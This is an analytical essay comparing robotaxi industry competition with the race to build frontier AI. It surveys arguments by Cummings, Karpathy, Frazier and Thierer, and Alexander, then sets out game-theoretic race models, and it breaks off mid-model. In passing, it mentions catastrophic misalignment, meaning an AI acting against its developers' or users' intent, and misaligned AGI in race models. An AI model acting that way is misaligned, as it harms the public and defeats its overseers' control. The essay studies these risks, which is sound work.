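# How robotaxi competition differs from the race to build frontier AI, and which of its lessons carry over

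## Robotaxi rivalry and frontier AI development: what is being compared

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver, within a set area and under set conditions. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. In both industries, a handful of companies compete under pressure to move fast, and their systems can do harm. The robotaxi industry already has a public record of permits, crashes and companies that gave up, so people who write about AI often draw lessons from it. Judging those lessons requires knowing how each industry works, who competes in it and over what, and when a lesson from one applies to the other.

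### Robotaxis

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5. At Level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2, it handles both, but the driver must watch the road constantly. A Level 3 system drives in certain conditions, and the human must take over when it signals. A Level 4 system drives within set limits without needing a human to take over, and it brings the car to a safe stop if something goes wrong. A Level 5 system would do the same on any road a person could drive. Robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles because they have limits by definition.

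Driver assistance and driverless operation are easy to confuse, partly because of product names. Tesla sells car owners a package called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which needs an attentive human at all times. *How Waymo outlasted the competition and made robo-taxis a real business* (Meyer, 2024) classes FSD as Level 2 and the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, as Level 4. The companies disagree about whether driver assistance can develop into driverless operation. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, began with a copilot system that let drivers let go of the controls and take them back when necessary, but Google concluded that this was unsafe. In August 2026 Waymo called the evolution of driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit", which *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) interprets as a criticism of Tesla.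 The case for Tesla's approach rests on the data its cars collect. According to Axios' *Mobility's new Big Three*, nearly 3.2 million Teslas drive around the United States every day, and the company uses what they record to improve its software.

Tesla now runs some cars with nobody at the wheel, so the dispute is still open. It is safer to leave Level 2 out of a comparison with AI, because a human is supposed to be watching those cars, and their crashes are poor evidence about machines that nobody supervises.

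Level 4 driving depends on an operational design domain: the roads, areas, speeds and conditions in which the maker intends an automated driving system to operate. The company can expand or shrink this domain. Waymo expanded its domain in October 2026, when it enlarged its service in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area within a week, according to Lambert (2026) in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. Earlier that year, it had shrunk the domain by suspending freeway driving for more than two months, then restored access gradually from the end of July, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

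A deployment permit is the official permission, often with conditions, that a company needs before offering its service to the public. In August 2026 California's regulator approved a Waymo expansion that covers 18 counties. The permit limits where Waymo can operate, but Waymo decides how much of that area to serve. Waymo said it would enter the new territory gradually, and Hubbard treats the larger area in Waymo's filings as a statement of intent more than a measure of growth.

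### Frontier models

Robotaxi systems and frontier models now share some training methods. Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), the third-quarter results of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, describes a first stage of training that builds basic driving skills. In the second stage, which uses reinforcement learning, the system drives repeatedly through simulated traffic and adjusts its decisions based on the results. Developers of frontier models use the same two stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection of writing and code, while the training procedure adjusts its parameters, the many numbers that determine its behavior. In post-training, people, other models or automatic checks score the model's answers, and the procedure adjusts the model to favor the kinds of answers that scored well.

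A developer's staff usually test a finished model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behavior before releasing it to the public. They may also use it to write code or help with experiments for the next model. This use of a model inside the company, before or without public release, is called internal deployment. Outside users get access later, often a few selected customers first and then anyone with an account.

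A developer can release a model in two ways. It can keep the model on computers it controls and let customers send requests, so the developer can still change the model or switch it off. Or it can publish the trained parameters, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then copy and run the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

Neither form has a close equivalent to an operational design domain. A robotaxi company can mark on a map where its cars will operate. A developer can forbid certain uses, train the model to refuse certain requests and block certain customers, but it sells the model as general-purpose and cannot list in advance the situations in which people will use it.

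### The competitors in December 2026

Waymo leads the robotaxi industry. In June 2026, Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* reported on an index from the advisory firm Autnmy AI that ranked Waymo first, followed by Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai, WeRide and Tesla. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Waymo's service had reached 14 cities by September. In the newest cities, Waymo began by gradually admitting people who had signed up. In October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone with the app could ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa.

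Tesla has expanded quickly since that ranking, when it ran fully driverless cars in three Texas cities. Its robotaxi service covers eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a report on the company's December 3 shareholder meeting. The Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, runs in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla plans to add Miami this month.

Amazon's Zoox is at an earlier stage. It competes with Waymo in San Francisco by offering free rides, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026). In Los Angeles it carries only staff and their families and friends, and it plans to open a public waitlist in 2027, according to TrustList's *Zoox robotaxis start driving in Los Angeles, beginning in Santa Monica*. A service that charges no fares does not quite meet the definition of a robotaxi, though the engineering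 is the same.

Uber abandoned its own self-driving cars in 2020 and now competes as a platform, matching riders with other companies' vehicles. According to Axios, it partners with nearly every developer and invests in a few so that Waymo does not become its only possible supplier. One of these partnerships is a service that uses Lucid's cars and Nuro's software. *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi* (Gil, 2026) reported that Uber planned to open that service in the Bay Area in late 2026 and in Houston by mid-2027.

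The three large Chinese companies are expanding both at home and abroad. Baidu's Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October, a count that seems to include test sites. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) describes a driverless commercial service in Dubai and tests in London and Hong Kong. Pony.ai has merged two zones in Guangzhou and in September began driverless trips for invited passengers in Zagreb. WeRide has become Uber's largest self-driving partner outside the United States by number of driverless robotaxis on the platform, according to *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (红星资本局, 2026). Pony.ai and WeRide both still lose money.

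In frontier AI, three American companies offer the strongest models that the public can use: Anthropic with Claude, OpenAI with GPT and Google with Gemini. Meta and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI business, also build large models but are behind those three. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and trail the American leaders by some months. Baidu also competes in frontier AI and released a new version of its Ernie model in November.

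Several owners therefore have a stake in both robotaxis and frontier AI. Alphabet owns Waymo and Google. Baidu runs Apollo Go and trains Ernie. Musk leads both Tesla and SpaceX, which are negotiating a possible merger, and Amazon owns Zoox and has invested in Anthropic. This overlap helps the comparison a little. If an owner is cautious with cars and bold with models, or the reverse, its wealth and general attitude to risk cannot fully explain the difference, and the products, rules or rivals are more likely to account for it.

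### Races, and what companies compete for

Companies can compete without racing. A race is competition that rewards being first or fastest so much that rivals are tempted to spend less on safety. This need not be true for every company in an industry. Pedro Pacheco, an analyst whom Meyer interviewed in 2024, thought that other self-driving companies might feel tempted to move too fast to justify themselves to investors, while Waymo could move cautiously because it had Google's income behind it. On his account, Waymo was under less pressure to race than some of its rivals.

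Hazards also differ in who bears the consequences when a company takes a shortcut. The consequences of a private hazard fall mainly on the company that took the risk, which gives it a reason to be careful. A shared hazard affects all rivals and the public, whoever took the risk, so a company's self-interest offers less protection. One proposal for frontier AI is pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance, by law or by agreement among developers.

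Rivals' aims also vary. They may want to be first, biggest or trusted, and different conduct helps them achieve each aim.

Being first is an advantage only if latecomers lose something by being late. 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026), an analysis of Pony.ai on a Chinese business site, casts doubt on how much they lose, because rivals are expanding at the same time and Pony.ai cannot keep city permits, carmakers' factories or outside capital to itself. Axios, by contrast, writes that if Tesla gets its driving software past its current obstacle, it "could be game over" for the others, since Tesla already has the cars, the chargers and low manufacturing costs. On the first view, the industry is an ordinary contest over service and cost, while on the second it is much more like a race. Companies may act on the second view whether or not it is right.

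Being biggest means having the most cars, riders or revenue. The June ranking mostly measured this, since autonomous operations, scale and revenue made up 70% of a company's score. Commercial partnerships, manufacturing and safety transparency made up the rest. A company can be late to a city and still become the biggest there. Free rides, such as Zoox's, look like an attempt to do this by giving up fares to gain riders.

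Trust is slower to build. Waymo's group product manager, Aman Nalavade, told Meyer that it takes time to "gain a community's trust". Some companies advertise their safety. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, put Apollo Go's record at about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record* (2026), but that ratio means little unless we know which crashes were counted for each. Insurance premiums are a better sign, because an insurer that underestimates risk loses money. Pony AI, which like Baidu benefits from the figure it reports, says that insuring one of its newest robotaxis now costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025.

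Developers of frontier AI can likewise compete to reach a new capability first, to have the most users, or to be the supplier that businesses and governments trust. Competition for trust can increase spending on safety, while competition to be first can reduce it. A company may well face both pressures at once, so the intensity of competition isn't enough to predict its effect on safety spending.

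### When a lesson carries over

A lesson from the robotaxi industry carries over to frontier AI if the mechanism that produced it also operates there. A resemblance between the industries is not enough. Both train neural networks with reinforcement learning, for instance, but that does not show whether the same rules would work for both. Testing a lesson requires identifying what caused the result in the robotaxi industry, then checking whether frontier AI has the same cause and whether anything there might cancel its effect.

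After two Waymo cars crashed into a pickup truck that was being towed in Phoenix, Meyer recounts, the company issued a software recall, meaning it filed a formal safety defect report with the US road safety regulator and fixed the defect with a software update. Waymo could correct its system after release because it can reach every car that runs its software. The lesson carries over to an AI developer that keeps its model on computers it controls. It doesn't carry over to an open-weight model, even one that may be almost identical to the hosted model as a piece of technology, because the developer can't reach the machines that hold the copies.

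Finding the mechanism behind an outcome is often the harder part. Waymo had largely avoided the grave accidents that derailed its rivals, and Meyer left open whether this was because of better safeguards or luck. If it was luck, Waymo's safety record offers no lesson for frontier AI.

A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that may stop a lesson from one applying to the other. For example, cars have wheels and AI models do not, but this matters only for lessons that depend on wheels. Comparisons of robotaxis with frontier AI usually rely on the first four differences below, but they should also include the fifth.

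1. Permits: a robotaxi company typically needs permission for each new territory, while a frontier developer can release a model to most of the world at once.
2. Visibility of harm: a crash happens at a known place to people one can identify, while much of the harm from AI models is diffuse, spread thinly over many people or reached through many steps, so that single cases are hard to see or to trace.
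3. Speed of scaling: a robotaxi company has to add cars and depots to serve more riders, while a developer can offer a finished model to new users almost immediately, as far as its computers allow.
4. Extent of the market: robotaxi companies compete for riders city by city, while frontier developers compete for customers in a market that is close to global.
5. Harm before release: a frontier model can do harm during testing or internal deployment, while it is still out of the public's sight, whereas a robotaxi under test does its harm on the open road.

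## Arguments already made from self-driving cars to AI

Several writers have used self-driving cars to predict how AI will develop or to argue how governments should regulate it. They draw on much the same history but reach conflicting conclusions. Most rely on one or two of the differences listed above and say little about the others.

### Cummings on regulation

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, agreed in late 2021 to become senior safety adviser at the US road safety regulator. Her 2023 article in IEEE Spectrum, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, presents five conclusions from her time there. Her main premise is that the AI in self-driving cars works on the same principles as large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Both use statistics to guess what comes next, whether a word or a steering input. She therefore expects other AI to fail in the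 ways that self-driving cars have failed.

Only one of Cummings's five conclusions is directly about competition. It starts with the claim that human errors in coding replace human errors in driving. The regulator had warned that a driver's error was only the last event in a chain, though supporters of automation often cite a statistic that drivers cause 94% of crashes. Automation moves the human error to the start of the chain, where it stays hidden until the wrong conditions expose it. Testing, mostly on real roads, reduces such errors. Cummings expects companies to cut corners to reach the market quickly unless regulation and industry standards stop them.

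Three conclusions are about the technology. The first is that AI fails in ways that are hard to predict. By May 2022 the regulator had received 758 complaints of Teslas braking hard for no obvious reason. The second is that statistical guesses can't replace judgment under uncertainty. In June 2022 a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn. It stopped halfway through a left turn, and the other car hit it. The third is that a model needs upkeep, because the world gradually becomes different from the data the model learned from. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into an articulated bus after its model used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where the rear would be.

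Her remaining conclusion is about the system around the car. A car that stops when it is uncertain may block an ambulance, and 20 Cruise cars that lost contact with their remote operators once caused a huge traffic jam. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings recounted a similar incident from December 2025, when a power outage in San Francisco left Waymo's cars waiting for remote operators and the city gridlocked. She warned that if a stopped car kept someone from reaching a hospital in time, the public might reject the technology altogether. That would affect competition indirectly, because careful companies would lose their customers along with the careless one.

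Cummings wants regulators to set operating boundaries for systems that use AI and issue permits based on them, but she opposes a ban or even a pause. The argument from cars to language models is weakest here, because a general-purpose model has no operational design domain to write into a permit. A regulator could still set boundaries for particular uses, such as in hospitals. Phil Koopman, another specialist in automated-car safety, makes a narrower argument. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, he extends the robotaxi lessons to AI "with a body", such as humanoid robots. This avoids the problem with permits but leaves out most of frontier AI.

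Cummings herself noted that a self-driving car can kill you, while a language model may give you nonsense. That difference has shrunk since 2023, because language models now write and run software as well as produce text. Her claim that they cannot cope with a lack of information is also hard to reconcile with the long projects they now complete. Her point about unpredictability has held up better. She told Physics Today that a language model may answer the same question differently each time, and she opposes putting such models in charge of weapons or nuclear reactors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a study of models carrying out multi-step tasks, found that larger models were often less consistent from one attempt to the next, although they were generally more robust and safer.

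### Karpathy on the march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022 and earlier worked at OpenAI. He wrote about self-driving as a case study for general AI in January 2024 and returned to the comparison in an October 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He first points out that good demonstrations came early. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself in 1986, and Karpathy had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in a Waymo car in about 2014. He thought then that the product was close, but it still took a long time.

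Karpathy's explanation is a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that works 99% of the time has two. He says each further nine takes about the same amount of work, though it cuts the failure rate tenfold. He thought Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or roughly one every two years, but he was unsure of the count. The number of nines a product needs depends on how bad a failure is. Patel put human drivers at one mistake every 400,000 miles, which is more than five nines per mile.

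Patel asked whether these limits apply to software. Karpathy thought that the one due to the harm a failure can cause mostly does. A mistake in production code can leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people, and he called the possible damage from software "almost unbounded". Casual programming is an exception because little depends on it. Patel added that an agent writes code constantly, so even if it made only one catastrophic mistake in seven years' worth of work, it would make that mistake in much less than seven years.

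Karpathy agreed that software avoids the cost of copying, and that bits are a million times easier to work with than anything physical. He was less sure that language models already supply the perception and common sense that self-driving engineers spent years building. Patel suggested that, if they do, moving AI into a new line of work is like taking a finished robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy still saw too many gaps in the models. He also expected AI to face questions of law, insurance and public opinion, including some equivalent of people putting traffic cones on Waymos.

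Programmers have since adopted AI much faster than cities adopted robotaxis. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Cal Newport surveyed more than 300 software developers and found that most had shifted from writing code to instructing agents. The agents can also complete larger tasks. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes software projects that would take people months or years, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. Redwood estimated in March 2026 that, on some kinds of easily checked work, public models succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person at least a month.

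Half the time is not even one nine. Such a model is useful anyway, because somebody can check the result and try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, while the chance that all of them succeed is p^k. With p at 0.5 and ten attempts, the first figure is about 99.9%, or three nines, and the second is about 0.1%. A programmer with a good test needs only one success. A robotaxi has to succeed every time, since it can't take back a left turn. (In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so retrying helps less than this.)

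Software therefore avoids the march of nines where checks are easy to run and catch every failure. Reliability on each attempt still matters where a test can miss the failure, as with a security hole, or where an agent does something irreversible. In February 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that this reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of model development, with moderate gains on one set of tasks and barely visible gains on another. Later models may do better.

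A test in September 2026 bears on Patel's point about common sense. *Scientists Download Frontier AI Model Into Self-Driving Car Let It Loose* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an attempt to have general-purpose frontier models drive a Toyota Corolla around a course. ChatGPT drove around a parking lot, according to Slashdot's *Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla* (2026). General training alone therefore gave it some driving ability. By Karpathy's standard, this is still only a demonstration, so perhaps the first nine of reliability.

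Karpathy's description of Waymo as running very few cars is out of date. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) shows how much driving the company has done without a human at the wheel. But Waymo still has more nines of reliability to add. It recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in April and May 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs or between cones marking a closed lane. *As AI enters the real world, it's going to crash* (Sullivan, 2026) takes the recall as a sign that AI in general will hit a plateau. The recall is weak evidence for that, because it shows that failures persist but not that Waymo has stopped reducing them.

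Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a forecast similar to Karpathy's in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Better technology let self-driving cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the technology again. Safety concerns limited how much each round could grow, so the process took more than two decades. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing itself, went through a similar loop in hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow progress like that of self-driving cars wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

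*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes this. It points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and argues that the loop was slow because current AI needs so much data, which future AI may not. It also argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Robotaxi companies have less room to move ahead this way, because even the most aggressive one needs a permit.

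The slow forecast is not very reassuring, even if it is right. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares self-driving to Covid in January 2020, when the numbers were small but growing exponentially. He adds that a gradual transition over ten years leads to the same outcome as a faster one, though it gives people some time to prepare, which they may or may not use well.

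### Frazier and Thierer on the cost of delay

In R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Cummings's. More than 278,000 people died in US motor vehicle crashes from 2018 to 2024. In 2017 Congress considered two bills, the SELF DRIVE Act and the AV START Act. Each would have created a federal framework for evaluating automated cars and overridden some state rules on their design and performance. Safety advocates warned that the public would become crash test dummies. Unions, trial lawyers and insurers also objected, and both bills failed.

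Frazier and Thierer argue that automated cars are far safer than human drivers and conclude that many people died because of the delay, though they don't claim that the bills would have prevented every death. They call the victims of excessive caution an "invisible graveyard" because nobody can identify the people an earlier rollout would have saved. They argue that policy should be based on real-world results, not speculative fears.

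They see the same mistake in the more than 1,500 AI proposals then pending across the United States. In their view, many of these would ban things that are already illegal, and together the proposals would split a national market into dozens of legal regimes while China moves ahead under a consistent national policy. They want Congress to stop states from regulating the training, evaluation and launch of leading models. States could still run literacy programs and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try products under relaxed rules. The warning about China fits poorly with the rest of their argument because it relies on a forecast of who will pull ahead rather than a measured result.

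The historical claim that the law was the main obstacle holds only if the cars were ready, but by Karpathy's account Tesla spent 2017 to 2022 gaining two or three nines of reliability and still had more to go. Robotaxis also weren't the only way to save lives. According to remarks published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026), driving in the United States is twice as deadly as in Canada or Australia, and automated cars don't explain the difference.

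The policy lesson could still be right for AI, but results can guide the rules only if someone can count the harms and society can survive those that happen in the meantime. Road deaths are among the easiest harms to count, and people still disagree about what the counts justify. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier relays an objection from medicine that a company whose experimental drug kills a patient cannot defend itself by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. He finds the arguments on both sides compelling.

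Being able to count harms also affects how companies compete. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the safer self-driving companies did better commercially, and think safety was part of the reason. Social media companies had weaker incentives to be safe, because it is much harder to trace a harm to a recommendation algorithm than to blame a crash on a car. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Frazier and Thierer's rule suits the first kind much better, because a lack of recorded damage is poor evidence of safety when nobody can trace the harm.

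A separate problem is whether society can recover from the first failure. After a fatal crash, the regulator can change the rules before the next one. But if a model helped someone start an epidemic, or if copies of a dangerous open-weight model had already spread widely, the first measured result might come too late to help. Calling such a risk speculative does not settle what to do about it. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment (an AI causing disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intent) speculative, yet they want governments to reduce the uncertainty and make society more resilient.

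The computer scientist Ion Stoica makes a more careful case for measured results. In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) argues that nobody can test a general-purpose system against every task, tool and setting it will meet. He would keep pre-release testing as a baseline and add continuous, independent assessment of what the system does after release, much as drivers need a license and then answer for how they drive. This handles the lack of an operational design domain better than Cummings's permits do. It is less useful against harm during internal deployment, because his assessment focuses on systems already in use in the outside world.

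### Alexander on races

People who oppose slowing AI down often say that China or another rival would then win the race. Scott Alexander answers them in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written before GPT-5 existed, using cars as an example. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich, but Toyota and Tesla became just as important, the balance of power between countries did not change, and every developed country has cars. He finds much the same with electricity and computers. Others have time to catch up because many small steps separate a first prototype from wide use.

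Nuclear weapons were an exception because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where being behind means having slightly worse planes. He thinks AI would be a true race only if, past some threshold, it improved its own intelligence so fast that a six-month lead became unassailable overnight. He doubts this will happen while computing power so often limits progress, and he thinks such a jump would leave no time to correct the AI's faults. People who consider AI an ordinary technology therefore have little reason to hurry, and those who expect the jump have good reason to worry about safety first.

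Robotaxis fit his general rule. Carnegie Mellon's 1986 self-driving truck did not give the university lasting dominance of the industry, and a company two years behind Waymo still has a service, though a smaller or clumsier one. Tesla improves its software with data from its cars, but each round of improvement requires more driving on real roads, which gives rivals time to respond.

But his argument is more about countries and the public than about companies. A company's owners want fortunes like those Benz and Ford made. Derek Thompson, summarizing Narayanan and Kapoor, cites railroads, Standard Oil and AT&T as examples of the bubbles, winner-take-all markets and monopolies that new technologies normally create. A robotaxi company might well skimp on safety to be first, even if nobody will care in fifty years which company was first.

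People now disagree about whether AI meets Alexander's condition. He belongs to the AI Futures Project, which expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. It predicts very steep growth but no sudden break, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to take over AI research gradually. Such a loop seems to have started, since models that complete month-long software projects can already do some of the work of building their successors. How fast it can run is much less clear, because experiments still need computing power and time.

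### What held the cars back

These writers could all agree that self-driving cars spread slowly, but they disagree about why. Their explanations largely determine which difference between the two industries they think matters.

Frazier and Thierer blame the law for the slow spread of self-driving cars. If they are right, permits are the important difference between cars and AI, and AI will spread quickly wherever governments don't require permission first. If Karpathy is right that the obstacle was reliability, AI will also spread slowly in any work where mistakes are serious and hard to catch, with or without permits. The AI Futures Project blames the amount of data a machine needs to learn driving, a limit that better models could remove. Cummings is more worried that companies put cars on the road before they understood how the cars fail, so she cares most about who checks a system before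 the public encounters it. Alexander considers the speed of the rollout irrelevant, because AI would differ from cars in being able to build its own successor.

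## Models and experiments on racing: what makes a race unsafe

Slow adoption does not by itself make companies careful. Economists and game theorists have built models of when a company will trade safety for speed. In a model, they can change the prize, the number of rivals or who pays for an accident while holding everything else constant, which nobody can do with a real industry. The models leave out much, and some contradict each other, often because they rest on different assumptions about what a company loses by coming second.

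### A race with one finish line

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winning team's safety level. The winning AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

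A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters. If μ is small, the teams are almost equally capable, and taking more risk can easily decide who wins.

The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win, so it gains εse/μ. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team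 would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, teams choose total safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

More teams make this race more dangerous because each team was less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. Enmity makes it more dangerous by raising the value of winning. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

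| Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls slightly, from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

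The assumptions that make this race so dangerous don't hold in a robotaxi market. The model has a single winner, but a robotaxi company that loses one city keeps the others. Teams in the model choose their safety level once, before the race is decided, while a robotaxi company chooses again with every software release and can slow down after a crash. A disaster in the model leaves every team with nothing, but when one company's robotaxi crashes, its rivals keep operating and may gain customers.

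Frontier AI fits the model better only if some disputed claims about it are true. A single winner would require something like the runaway self-improvement that Alexander doubts, and a disaster that ends everything would have to be far worse than any failure so far.

### Who pays for the accident

An example with money illustrates the difference between private and shared hazards. Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100 and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 50. If only one goes fast, its chance of winning rises by 20 percentage points, but it also takes on a 5% chance of an accident costing 600, an expected cost of 30. If both go fast, their chances of winning are even again, and either may have an accident.

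If a firm must pay the full cost of any accident that is its fault, it gains 20 from speed but loses 30. Each firm then does better by staying safe whatever its rival does, so both stay safe and each has an expected payoff of 50.

If the two firms instead split the cost of any accident, speeding still gains a firm 20 but costs it only 15, so both go fast. Each then expects 50 from the prize, minus 15 for its own possible accident and 15 for its rival's, which leaves 20. Both would prefer the 50 they had before, but a firm that slows down alone expects only 15.

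A smaller prize can make the race safe again, even though the firms still split the loss. If they compete for 50, as they might in a local market, a firm gains only 10 from speed, which is less than the unchanged cost of 15.

| Who pays for an accident | Prize | Gain from speed | Cost of speed to the firm | Both firms | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm at fault | 100 | 20 | 30 | stay safe | 50 |
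| Both firms, half each | 100 | 20 | 15 | go fast | 20 |
| Both firms, half each | 50 | 10 | 15 | stay safe | 25 |
| Firm at fault a third, bystanders the rest | 100 | 20 | 10 | go fast | 40 |

The last row shows a risk with robotaxis. A crash harms passengers, pedestrians and other drivers before it harms any company. If the law makes the firm pay only 200 of the 600, both firms go fast and still do fairly well, while people on the road bear a combined expected loss of 40. With a prize of 100, a firm prefers to stay safe only if it has to pay more than 400 of the 600.

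Robotaxi risk is therefore private only to the extent that a company bears the losses from the harm it causes, through compensation, insurance premiums, lost permits and lost riders. These losses can be large, as Cruise's collapse showed. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and careful rivals may suffer part of the damage if a crash turns the public against all robotaxis, as Cummings fears.

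### When waiting makes nobody safer

In the example, a firm that stays safe removes its own part of the danger. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which waiting doesn't remove that part. Two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize. If the AI turns out to be misaligned, both suffer the same loss, D, whoever deployed it.

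Each player compares going first with going second. D appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out. Using the earlier numbers, suppose one of the two firms is certain to launch, and the launch has a 5% chance of a disaster that costs each firm 300. The firm that goes first gets the prize of 100 minus an expected loss of 15, while the other firm gets only the expected loss, so going first is better by 100. If the disaster would cost each firm 3,000, the expected loss rises to 150, but going first is still better by 100. The firm that launches now expects to end up 50 worse off than if nobody had launched, but it launches anyway because going second would leave it 150 worse off.

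Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy despite an expected loss. The region grows with D, the size of the disaster, because a larger disaster makes deployment worth less but doesn't discourage anyone from going first. This contradicts the common intuition that a big enough danger must make everyone stop.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will press ahead regardless. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first.

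Tan proposes eliminating the suicide region either by making the player who deploys liable for 2D, the full damage to both players, or by sharing enough of the prize with the runner-up to make coming second tolerable. On this account, smaller accidents will not act as warnings that slow the race, because they don't change the prize.

Liability is hard to rely on when a disaster might leave no court to enforce it. Tan replies that a developer cannot know beforehand whether a failure would be total or partial, so the fear of paying for a partial failure discourages the developer from risking either. That seems right, but bankruptcy limits the penalty. If D is as large as Tan has in mind, no company could pay twice that amount, and the part it couldn't pay would not deter it.

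Robotaxi companies are less likely to fall into this trap because a company that comes second can still make money. Earlier work by Weeds, which Tan discusses, shows that when a technology is uncertain enough, rivals may all hold back. A robotaxi company can let a rival try a difficult city first and learn from what goes wrong.

### When companies can watch and respond

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, also assume a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but they reach a more hopeful result. At every moment, each of two firms chooses how fast to advance its technology, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than a firm at full speed. Once the more capable firm's technology is above the threshold, a disaster becomes possible, and the risk tends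 to rise the further above it the technology gets. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate, β, with its rival's.

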